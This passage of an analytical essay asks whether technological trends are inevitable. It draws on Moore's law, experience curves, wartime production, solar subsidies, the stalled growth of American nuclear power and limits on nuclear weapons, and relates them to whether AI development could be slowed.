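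Even so, transistor counts since 1971 fit a two-year doubling closely. Chip prices are much less regular, so they are weaker evidence for determinism. In Flamm's quality-adjusted figures, memory prices fell 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, 20% a year from 1985 to 1994, and 64% a year between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998.

Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it bought materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies, which had to be ready at the same time. Moore and his colleagues therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. In 1992 Moore led a workshop in Texas at which about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked on a 15-year technology plan, or roadmap. According to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), when the organisers updated it in 1994, they assumed that chips would go on becoming four times as complex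 every three years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how a slowdown would unfold, so the historical pace stayed in the plan. Many organisations then used the roadmap to draw up their own development plans and decide what to invest in.

The industry also set out to speed up progress. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, began in the late 1980s with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. From 1992 it aimed to shorten the gap between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports that one generation arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had predicted, and that the 1997 roadmap made two years the standard gap. Each generation roughly halves the area of a component, so the change raised annual growth in component density from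 about 26% to 41%.

Flamm thinks the coordination helped, but also names stronger global competition as a cause. No comparison group could separate the two effects, because the roadmaps came to include all the major chipmakers. Flamm was one of the officials behind the government's policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, and may be inclined to think well of it.

On a chart of transistor counts, Slate Star Codex marks the year 1980, when engineers invented a way to print circuits with deep ultraviolet lasers. The invention helped chipmakers keep shrinking transistors, but the line doesn't bend there. A steady line is what one would expect if engineers worked harder wherever progress lagged. Critics judge safety and clean air laws by whether the trend bends, and by that test neither the laser nor any other invention in the history of the chip made a difference.

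### The research effort behind the line

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured how much work it took to keep Moore's law going. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years is a constant growth rate of about 35% a year. To count the researchers behind this growth, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides the total research spending of the main chip and equipment companies by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to it in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year.

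The working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) puts the industry's increase at between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted. The low figure includes only the part of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors. The paper includes once-important companies such as Fairchild, because leaving out early companies would exaggerate the increase. Intel alone would have been a misleading guide, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

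If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, growth in 2014 would have been higher than the 2% a year we get by dividing 35% by 18. Research productivity probably fell because engineers used up the easier ideas first, and fewer engineers would have used them up more slowly. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because effort rose so fast.

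A simple model allows for this. Suppose research productivity depends only on how far chips have already advanced, and falls as they advance at the rate that the data imply. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate t years after 1971 is then

growth rate = 35% / (1 + 0.068·t)

The familiar straight line would have curved, with chip density growing about 9% a year by 2014. At that rate, density doubles every eight years instead of every two. Chips in 2014 would have been roughly as dense as they actually were in 1991.

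The calculation assumes that the researchers caused the progress, but the identity cannot establish this. Measured research productivity would have fallen by the same factor of 18 if chips had improved on schedule by themselves and the companies' increased spending had achieved nothing. Competing companies are unlikely to have wasted that much money for four decades, although some of the extra research may well have duplicated other work. Better evidence would come from a case in which an input changed for reasons unrelated to the technology. This literature has no such case for chips, but there is one for manufacturing.

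### How production can pass for time

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is called Wright's law, and its graph is called an experience curve. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing the job.

Economists also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) describes progress under this law as "inexorable", because it depends on time and not on anything people control, such as research. Under Wright's law, by contrast, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

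Yet the two laws can produce exactly the same curve. Let c be the cost of one unit and Q the cumulative production, meaning all the units that anyone has made so far. Wright's law is

c = A·Q^(−w)

where A is a constant and w sets how fast costs fall with experience. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g from a starting value Q₀, then Q = Q₀·e^(gt), and substituting gives

c = (A·Q₀^(−w))·e^(−w·g·t)

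The part in brackets is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, at the rate w·g. That is Moore's law, derived from Wright's.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. If cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year (a yearly factor of √0.8, or 0.894). If it doubles every four years, the cost falls by about 5.4% a year (the fourth root of 0.8, or 0.946). Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and someone who has seen only the steeper one can't tell from it that slower growth in production would have led to the other.

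Nagy and colleagues tested the laws on the records of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, each covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. Forecast accuracy depended about ten times more on how predictable the technology was than on which law they used.

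The two laws nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and under that condition they coincide. Devendra Sahal had pointed out this possibility in 1979. When Nagy and colleagues calculated w from the growth rates of cost and production, the result closely matched the w they measured directly. Their data contained too few exceptions to exponential growth to decide between the laws. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. The success of forecasts based on time is therefore not evidence that the passage of time causes costs to fall.

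A neat experience curve is not evidence for Wright's law, which says that producing more lowers cost, because cause and effect may run the other way. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it. Suppose that cost falls 10% a year regardless of production, that every 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, and that sales would grow 20% a year even at a constant price. Production then grows about 30% a year while cost falls 10%. Plotting cost against production gives a neat experience curve with a 20% fall per doubling, although production has no effect on cost. A government that subsidised production because of this curve would not reduce the cost. The economist William Nordhaus described this problem in 2014.

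The table starts from a cost of 100 and shows the cost ten years later under three assumptions. Each assumption is consistent with a past in which production doubled every two years and costs fell 10.6% a year.

| Cause of the fall in cost | Cost if production keeps doubling every 2 years | Cost if production slows to doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 33 | 33 |
| Half time, half production | 33 | 43 |
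| Production only | 33 | 57 |

The first column of costs is the same in every row, so we cannot tell which row is right from data on the steady period, however much we collect. The same problem arises for AI, with computing power in place of production.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost falls by a steady average amount, plus or minus a random disturbance, and the next year's change starts from the new level. The model described the size of past forecasting errors well. In this model, nothing pulls the cost back to its old trend line after a shock, so a bad year causes a lasting delay. If AI capability behaved the same way, progress lost to a temporary policy would stay lost unless people made a special effort to catch up.

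### What American war production showed

To separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of production, researchers need a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost, such as the Second World War. American defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders for particular weapons surged, levelled off and fell as strategy changed.

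Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected records of this production, some of them from the Ford company's archives and a formerly secret government handbook. The war is so informative because output fell as well as rose. Ford began making one of its armoured cars in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours of work needed for each car kept falling throughout, as the total number Ford had built grew. If the savings had come simply from making many cars at once, the hours should have gone back up when output dropped.

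The car alone cannot rule out time as the cause, since the calendar also kept moving. For that, Lafond and colleagues compared many products whose production had risen and fallen at different rates, using the equation

monthly change in log cost = −a − b × (monthly change in log cumulative production)

Here a is the monthly fall in cost that happens regardless of how much is made, and b is the effect of experience. In the data on labour, the hours needed per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month. Cumulative production grew by about 20% a month and b was 0.217, so experience accounts for about 4.4 points of the fall. The time trend, a, accounts for the remaining 2.2 points.

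| Data | Coverage | Share of fall due to experience | Share due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 67% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 military products | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 46% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". So both pure laws are wrong for these products, and the middle row of the earlier table is the best guide.

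Several methods gave similar results for the labour data. For the contract prices, however, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, though with so few branches the margin of error was wide. They also had to guess how much of each product companies had made before the war. Other plausible guesses often gave time a larger share, but never more than about 70%. The effect of experience also varied a great deal between products, so the average of one-half is a poor guide to any particular technology.

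*Learning By Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), a study of aircraft factories, supports the main finding and helps explain it. The military tended to send orders to factories that were already becoming more productive, so a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of the orders. Ilzetzki therefore used shifts in military strategy that changed demand for whole types of aircraft, regardless of which factory made them. Extra orders still raised productivity, mostly at factories already working close to full capacity. Productivity didn't rise there automatically as more aircraft were built, but because managers with more orders than they could fill modernised their methods, reduced absenteeism and staff turnover, and passed work to smaller plants.

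### How governments built a market for solar panels

Solar panels have one of the best-known experience curves, and governments deliberately created much of that experience. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how the lead passed from one country to another.

Bell Labs, in the United States, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the US space programme bought cells for satellites, for which it would pay almost any price. After the 1973 oil crisis, the federal government funded research and bought panels for use on the ground. Panels then cost around $100 per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars. The Reagan administration cut the solar budget in the early 1980s.

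Japan had begun its own research programme in 1974 and continued it after oil became cheap again. From 1994 the government paid households up to half the cost of putting solar panels on their roofs, and reduced the subsidy as the panels became cheaper. The subsidy created a market of ordinary consumers, which demand from satellites and remote telephone masts could not have done.

Germany created a much larger one with a law in 2000 that obliged grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The price began at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the cost of coal power, and an amendment in 2004 raised it to 57 cents for small rooftop systems. This made solar panels a safe investment for anyone with a roof, and German electricity customers paid for the scheme through their bills.

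Chinese companies supplied many of the panels. Suntech, founded in 2001 with backing from the city of Wuxi, was one of several that bought equipment abroad and built factories to make panels mainly for export. Local governments and state banks helped them expand, and in 2011 China introduced a guaranteed price for solar electricity at home. Panel prices fell from around $4 a watt in 2008 to less than $1 in 2012 and about 40 cents in 2019.

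The decline was interrupted in the mid-2000s, when subsidised demand outran the supply of refined silicon and prices rose for a time. Nagy and colleagues, who had data up to 2009, treated the rise as temporary and extended the long-run trend. They forecast that electricity from household panels would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. Coal power at the time cost roughly 5 cents at the plant. They also noted that solar production had been doubling about every three years. If that growth suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

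No one can say exactly how much of the fall in price was due to the subsidies, because panels trade on a world market and there are no countries where they stayed expensive to use as a comparison. But the war results suggest a range. Suppose subsidies had raised cumulative production to 16 times what it would otherwise have been, which is four extra doublings. If experience explains all of a 20% curve, panels would cost 41% of their price without subsidies. If experience explains only half of the curve, they would cost 64%. Both figures leave out the effect of research that the same governments paid for, which would appear in the time trend.

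### Would profit have supplied the effort anyway?

A determinist can accept all this and reply that the inputs were inevitable. Better chips and cheaper energy make money, so companies would have paid for the research and built the factories whatever governments did.

The history of chips gives this view considerable support. Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and new generations of chips kept arriving every two years. Flamm also reports that people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace because the cost of each new generation was eating into profits. These calls had no effect, because no company dared to slow down while its rivals might reach the market first with a better product.

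The early history of the chip supports the reply less well. Drago points out that the Apollo programme provided a stable early market for integrated circuits, well before a large civilian market existed. The roadmaps also depended on a law from the 1980s that partly exempted research consortia from antitrust rules. Without it, companies that jointly planned when to introduce new technology might have faced prosecution. And if profit drives the research, then anything that changes the profit, including taxes and limits on sales, also changes the pace of the research.

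For solar panels the reply is much weaker. In 2000 hardly anyone could make money by selling solar electricity to the grid at the market price. A company that sold panels at a loss for years to learn how to make them cheaply could not have counted on getting its money back, because competitors would have copied much of what it learned. Without subsidies, companies would still have sold panels for satellites and remote places, but production would have grown more slowly. Cheap solar power would probably have come eventually, but the subsidies brought it forward, perhaps by decades, at a time when countries were choosing which power stations to build.

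The wartime evidence counts against the reply in two ways. First, military orders lowered costs even though the government cared more about speed than price, so there is no reason to think that only commercial demand can lower them. Second, productivity rose quickly even though the profit motive for cutting costs was much weaker than in an ordinary market. Wartime contracts allowed the government to renegotiate the price afterwards and leave the manufacturer a "fair profit", typically between 5% and 13%. A company that halved its costs could hope for more orders, but it could not simply keep the savings.

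Policy may also have affected the time trend, which accounts for a third to three-fifths of the wartime fall in costs. The trend covers everything that lowered costs apart from experience with the particular product. Some of that would no doubt have happened without the orders, but the trend also includes knowledge from other industries and the benefits of research, which the federal government was rapidly expanding at the time.

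We cannot tell from the war what private companies would have done without it. Wartime factories also mass-produced mostly fixed designs, whereas chips and solar panels changed constantly, and the aim was to speed production up rather than to hold a technology back. The experience curve implies that lower demand slows the fall in costs but does not reverse it, because cumulative production never goes down. A government that cuts demand can therefore delay cheaper products, but it cannot make people forget how to build the ones they already have.

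## Nuclear power: a growth curve that broke

From 1965 to 1973, American nuclear power capacity grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Then utilities stopped ordering reactors, and capacity today is roughly what it was in 1990. Reactors also became more expensive as more were built, unlike chips and solar panels. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, a study of 107 American plants, that the cost of building a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. A steep, regular trend can therefore break. Whether policy broke this one is harder to say, because regulation, accidents, interest rates and demand for electricity all changed within about ten years.

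### What a forecaster could see in 1973

In 1955 the world had two power reactors, with a combined capacity of 7.4 megawatts. By 1965 it had 66, with about 7,000 megawatts, or 7 gigawatts (GW). In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goodman and Krymm expected 92 GW by the end of 1975. A large reactor of that period produced about 1 GW.

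For the United States, EIA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011*, from the government's Energy Information Administration, gives 0.8 GW in 1965 and 22.7 GW in 1973. A straight line through the natural logarithms of the nine yearly figures is

log(capacity in GW) = −0.02 + 0.386·t

where t is the number of years since 1965. That means growth of 47% a year, or a doubling time of about 22 months, and the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms.

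This line reaches 727,000 GW in 2000, about 900 times the capacity of all American power stations in that year, and nobody sensible would have extended it that far. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected growth to slow a great deal. In *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), it forecast between 825 and 1,500 GW by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Reaching that range required growth of only 16 to 18% a year from the end of 1972. The country had 98 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. EIA's *Electric Net Summer Capacity* (2026) gives a total of 812 GW for power stations of every kind that year, so even the AEC's low forecast for nuclear power alone was larger than the whole system.

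| Year | Line fitted to 1965–73 | AEC forecast of December 1974 | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 320 GW | 85–112 GW | 52 GW |
| 1985 | 2,200 GW | 231–275 GW | 79 GW |
| 1990 | 15,300 GW | 410–575 GW | 100 GW |
| 2000 | 727,000 GW | 850–1,400 GW | 98 GW |

The Atomic Energy Commission had evidence from actual reactors and orders as well as a growth curve. In March 1974 it counted 44 reactors with operating licences, 54 under construction and 109 on order. Their combined capacity was 197.5 GW, about twice the most nuclear capacity the United States has ever had.

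Forecasts of American nuclear capacity became less accurate as more data came in. Goodman and Krymm list forecasts for 1980 that rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971. Actual capacity in 1980 was 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast, made before the boom, was the closest. The IAEA's reference case for world capacity in 2000 was 3,600 GW, about ten times the actual figure.

Part of the mistake was overestimating growth in electricity demand. Forecasters were confident that consumption would keep growing 7 to 8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7%, total American generating capacity would have risen from 336 GW in 1970 to about 2,560 GW in 2000, three times the real figure. The middle of the AEC's range for nuclear power was 45% of that total, but the actual nuclear share of capacity in 2000 was 12%. The nuclear forecast was therefore about 12 times the actual figure. Overestimating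 total capacity accounts for a factor of about 3, and overestimating the nuclear share accounts for a factor of nearly 4. This split understates the importance of demand, because a new kind of power station gains share mainly when utilities need new stations, and slow growth meant that they needed few.

### Orders stopped before the accidents

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

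A chart of capacity doesn't show how sudden this break was. A reactor took about seven years to build in 1970 and twelve by 1980, so capacity more than quadrupled between 1973 and 1990 from old orders alone. As late as 1979, *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO, included a scenario in which nuclear growth continued on its current trend. Reactor orders would have given a much earlier warning than capacity did.

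The nuclear industry's decline began before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, though many people blame that accident for it. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of the cancellations came before 1979. The accident probably raised the cost of plants then under construction, and it may have helped prevent a recovery.

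Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, make a similar case about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They followed 34 countries and found that the number of operating reactors grew more slowly after 1986, especially in democracies, where the average country added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year. But a reactor that started up in 1988 had usually been ordered in the 1970s. In the United States, at least, the number of reactors levelled off after 1986 mostly because utilities had finished the plants they ordered by 1973.

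Makarin and colleagues' evidence on politics fits the dates better. After Chernobyl, members of Congress tended to vote against nuclear power more often when they had received more money from fossil fuel companies, a link that did not exist before the accident. That could help explain why the United States did not resume building reactors, but not why it had stopped.

### Demand, interest rates and regulation

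Slower growth in electricity demand best fits the timing of the collapse in orders. Electricity use had grown about 7% a year from 1960 until oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. By the late 1970s, it was growing about 3% a year. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. According to Koomey and Hultman's figures, this margin rose to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed at 30% or more through 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order any power station, especially one that would take ten years to build.

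Borrowing was expensive too. Suppose a company spends its construction budget evenly over n years and pays interest at rate r. By the time the plant opens, each dollar of the budget has cost

(e^(r·n) − 1) / (r·n)

dollars. At 10% interest, a plant that takes seven years costs 45% more than its budget, and one that takes twelve years costs 93% more. American interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. Delays and high rates made each other worse, and the bill was the same whether the cause of the delay was an inspector, a lawsuit or a utility that no longer needed the plant. For that reason we should distrust any account that assigns regulation or interest rates a fixed percentage of the blame.

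Construction was also becoming more expensive before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute reports that costs, excluding interest, rose 190% among the 48 reactors that companies began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the rise in the cost of a single reactor design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. In its cost database, the Department of Energy attributed the increase to a growing number of safety rules, and to redesign and rework when rules changed during construction. But interviews with workers showed that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management. Tools and materials were missing, and crews got in each other's way.

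Containment buildings, the airtight shells around reactors, became more expensive to build between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff interfering directly with the work. Regulation's full share is probably higher, because rules also influenced the design and may have hurt morale. The estimate covers only direct containment costs, which were 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant, so it may not hold for the rest of the plant.

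Costs also varied widely under the same federal rules. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a history from the American Enterprise Institute, puts construction costs at nearly $11,000 per kilowatt for plants that opened after Three Mile Island. Yet the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that St. Lucie-2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

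Local opposition probably explains some of the variation. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in those with more environmentalist politics, but coal plants did not. Higher labour or concrete prices in those states should have raised the cost of both kinds of plant. The study rightly calls its evidence suggestive, since states differ in many other ways.

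Finally, a 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers. Utilities had been able to pass cost overruns on to their customers, but in a competitive market investors had to bear them. The law may have discouraged new orders as much as the safety rules did, although it was not meant to stop nuclear power.

### Similar reactors, different countries

Weak demand was not enough to break the curve, because France also had weak demand and kept building. In 1973 French planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used only 430. Yet EDF, the state electricity company, "did not abandon a single order", according to Global Chance, which criticises the resulting overcapacity. EDF ordered 16 reactors in 1974 alone. France built them under an American licence, so it did not have better technology. By 2024 France had 63 GW of nuclear capacity and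 the United States had 97 GW, according to EIA's *The United States operates the world’s largest nuclear power plant fleet* (2025), although France had only about a fifth of the population.

French costs rose too, though researchers disagree about how much. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found a substantial increase despite central planning, standard designs and stable rules. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque) used figures the national audit office released in 2012. It concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase, and that EDF learned to build more cheaply when it repeated a reactor of the same size and type.

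In South Korea, costs fell by half, from $3,527 per kilowatt for the first reactor in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair dated 1997, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. The country began by importing designs that others had already tried, and one company designs, builds and runs all the plants. The Breakthrough Institute's study of 349 reactors in seven countries concludes from such cases that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive.

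Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that these figures leave out interest. Including interest would probably widen the gap between the two countries, because South Korea has built its reactors much faster than the United States has. A more serious problem is that few independent auditors have checked the Korean costs.

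West Germany had plenty of coal, and its construction costs rose less than America's. Its nuclear growth broke later, for plainly political reasons. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government closed about half of the country's reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023. High building costs cannot explain the closure of plants that were already running. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2011 closures cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, because power stations burned more fossil fuel, which polluted the air.

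Policy therefore had a large influence on nuclear growth, but in France it sustained that growth when weaker demand might have ended it. The French government had a strong motive to keep building. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* notes that France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, while Britain and West Germany had coal and the United States was the world's largest oil producer.

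### The substitutes objection

That difference supports the determinists' case. Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology is easy to constrain when it has substitutes "that work about as well for nearly as cheap". Americans could give up new reactors and still have electricity, because coal and gas could supply it. On this view, the nuclear slowdown is weak evidence about technologies that have no substitute, and nuclear weapons would be a better test.

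Drago responds that they have narrowed their claim. Earlier in the same essay, they write that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the prerequisites exist, but by this point they claim only that technologies with a decisive advantage are inevitable. Drago calls this narrower claim unfalsifiable.

The best answer to Drago is to measure, before anyone knows the outcome, how replaceable a technology is. One measure is how much more it would cost to get the same result without it. The determinists' claim then becomes a testable prediction that restraint is rarer where this extra cost is higher.

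Goodman and Krymm made such a calculation for nuclear power in 1975. Fuel for a kilowatt-hour of electricity would cost at most 0.4 cents in a reactor and 1.6 cents in an oil-fired station. A nuclear plant running 65% of the time would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay its higher building cost in three or four years. They reasoned that, on economic grounds alone, almost every large new power station after 1980 should be nuclear, except in countries with a lot of unused coal or hydropower.

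This predicted fairly well which countries would build. France, Japan and South Korea went ahead, while the United States, which had coal, stopped. It failed for Italy, which had very little coal but closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Barnett and his co-authors could reply that Italy could import gas, as well as nuclear electricity from France. But if imports count as a substitute, they have to state that in advance, and very few countries would then lack one.

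The calculation also depended on forecasts of oil prices and building costs, and the forecasts of building costs were far too low. So it is possible to test in advance whether people can do without a technology, but the result will sometimes be wrong.

Drago also points out that people can create substitutes, as governments did by subsidising renewable energy, so whether a technology is replaceable depends partly on policy.

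Barnett and his co-authors say AI has no substitute, but measuring the extra cost of doing without it would give a less absolute answer. If governments capped the capability of new models, the nearest substitutes would be the best permitted model and human workers. Using them instead of the stronger model might add almost nothing to the cost of routine letters and a great deal to the cost of drug research or weapons design. The Mechanize essay doesn't estimate these costs. With such estimates, Barnett and his co-authors could predict which limits on AI are likely to fail.

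### Restarts and new orders in 2026

American demand for electricity is rising again, partly because of AI data centres. *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026) describes an attempt to restart three closed plants with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW and up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. They are Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. No commercial reactor is known to have restarted after its owner began decommissioning it.

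All three plants closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive. The Three Mile Island reactor, for example, shut in 2019 with a licence that ran to 2034. Two of the plants now have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for large amounts of carbon-free power. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft and Google as backers. The same reactors lost money a few years ago, so their revival suggests that price and government support matter a great deal.

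New reactors are a harder test. The estimated cost of two in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned another pair in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Amazon and Google are nevertheless investing in small reactors, and the French government wants six more large ones, according to the Belfer Center. In its baseline projection for 2026, EIA expects American nuclear capacity to reach only 99 GW in 2050, barely more than today, while the nuclear share of electricity falls from 17% to between 12 and 15%. EIA could be as wrong as the AEC was, but it does not assume a return to the old curve.

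Germany abandoned nuclear power. Utilities in the United States kept most of their reactors but gave up expansion for more than three decades, and the restarts will add only about 2% to capacity. The US case could be described as a long delay. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace criticises the habit of treating any delay that is not permanent as no delay at all.

Meanwhile, power stations burned coal and gas that reactors could have replaced. Makarin and colleagues estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because of the slowdown after Chernobyl. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not estimate how much harm from meltdowns the slowdown prevented.

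## Nuclear weapons: restraint under strong military incentives

No conventional weapon can replace a nuclear one in the way that gas can replace nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues therefore call nuclear weapons the "true test" of whether humanity can control technology. They think humanity failed it, because many countries built the weapons and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts. Whether they are right depends on the measure. The United States built the first bomb within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission. The number of nuclear-armed states, the number of warheads and the size of the largest bombs each followed a different trend.

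### The bomb arrived, but in few countries

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union did so in 1949. The far more powerful hydrogen bomb looks like another simultaneous invention. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of the largest Soviet bomb, reports that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable American design in 1951. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, developed one in 1954, apparently on their own, although spies had told them about the early American work.

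The determinists are right, then, that the weapon arrived, but when it arrived probably depended on the war. The American government put more than 100,000 people to work on the first bomb because it was at war and feared that Germany would build one first. A peacetime government would probably not have spent so much on an unproven idea.

Nuclear weapons spread to other countries much more slowly than people feared. At *The President's News Conference* of March 21, 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. He had given an even shorter timetable in a 1960 election debate, reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003). But in the debate he spoke of nations with a "nuclear capacity", which may have meant only the ability to build a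 bomb.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | Number Kennedy feared | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The actual numbers include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons but probably had them by 1967. Today there are nine nuclear states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

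Kennedy's 1963 warning came with the condition "unless we are successful", because he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He was estimating what would happen if that effort failed, and he had a reason to make the estimate alarming. The dates on which states acquired nuclear weapons give a second estimate. Seven states had them by 1974, with a new state joining about every five years after the first. At that pace, there would be about 18 nuclear states today. Instead, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since 1974, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Seven dates are weak evidence of a trend, but the slowdown is large.

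### Fewer warheads

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 12,187 were left in January 2026, a fall of 83%. Their estimate appears in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Most of the fall in the number of warheads came after the Cold War ended, when neither side needed so many weapons. Treaties, the usual explanation and the one PBS gives, surely helped, since they let each side check what the other was doing. But in 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range warheads without a treaty, and the American stockpile had been shrinking since 1967, before any treaty limited it. Governments made these cuts deliberately, so they count as interventions, but we can't tell how many warheads would remain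 if the two sides had never signed a treaty.

### The end of ever larger bombs

Of the four measures, the size of the largest bomb looked most like today's AI capability curves. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 was as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. An American device reached 10 million tons, or 10 megatons, in 1952, and another reached 15 megatons in 1954. On October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, now known as Tsar Bomba, at half the strength its design allowed. The record had grown 2,500-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 17 months. Ten more years at that pace would have led to a bomb of about 6,000 megatons. In 1954 Teller had already told an official committee that his laboratory was designing one of 10,000 megatons.

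Nobody has exploded a bigger bomb than Tsar Bomba. By 2021 the most powerful weapon in the American arsenal had a yield of 1.2 megatons.

Part of the reason is physics. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance r at which it does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield Y:

r ∝ Y^(1/3), so the area destroyed ∝ Y^(2/3)

A bomb with ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 times the area, but it also weighs roughly ten times as much. Ten 10-megaton bombs would destroy more than twice as much area as one 100-megaton bomb, and they would be easier for aircraft and missiles to carry.

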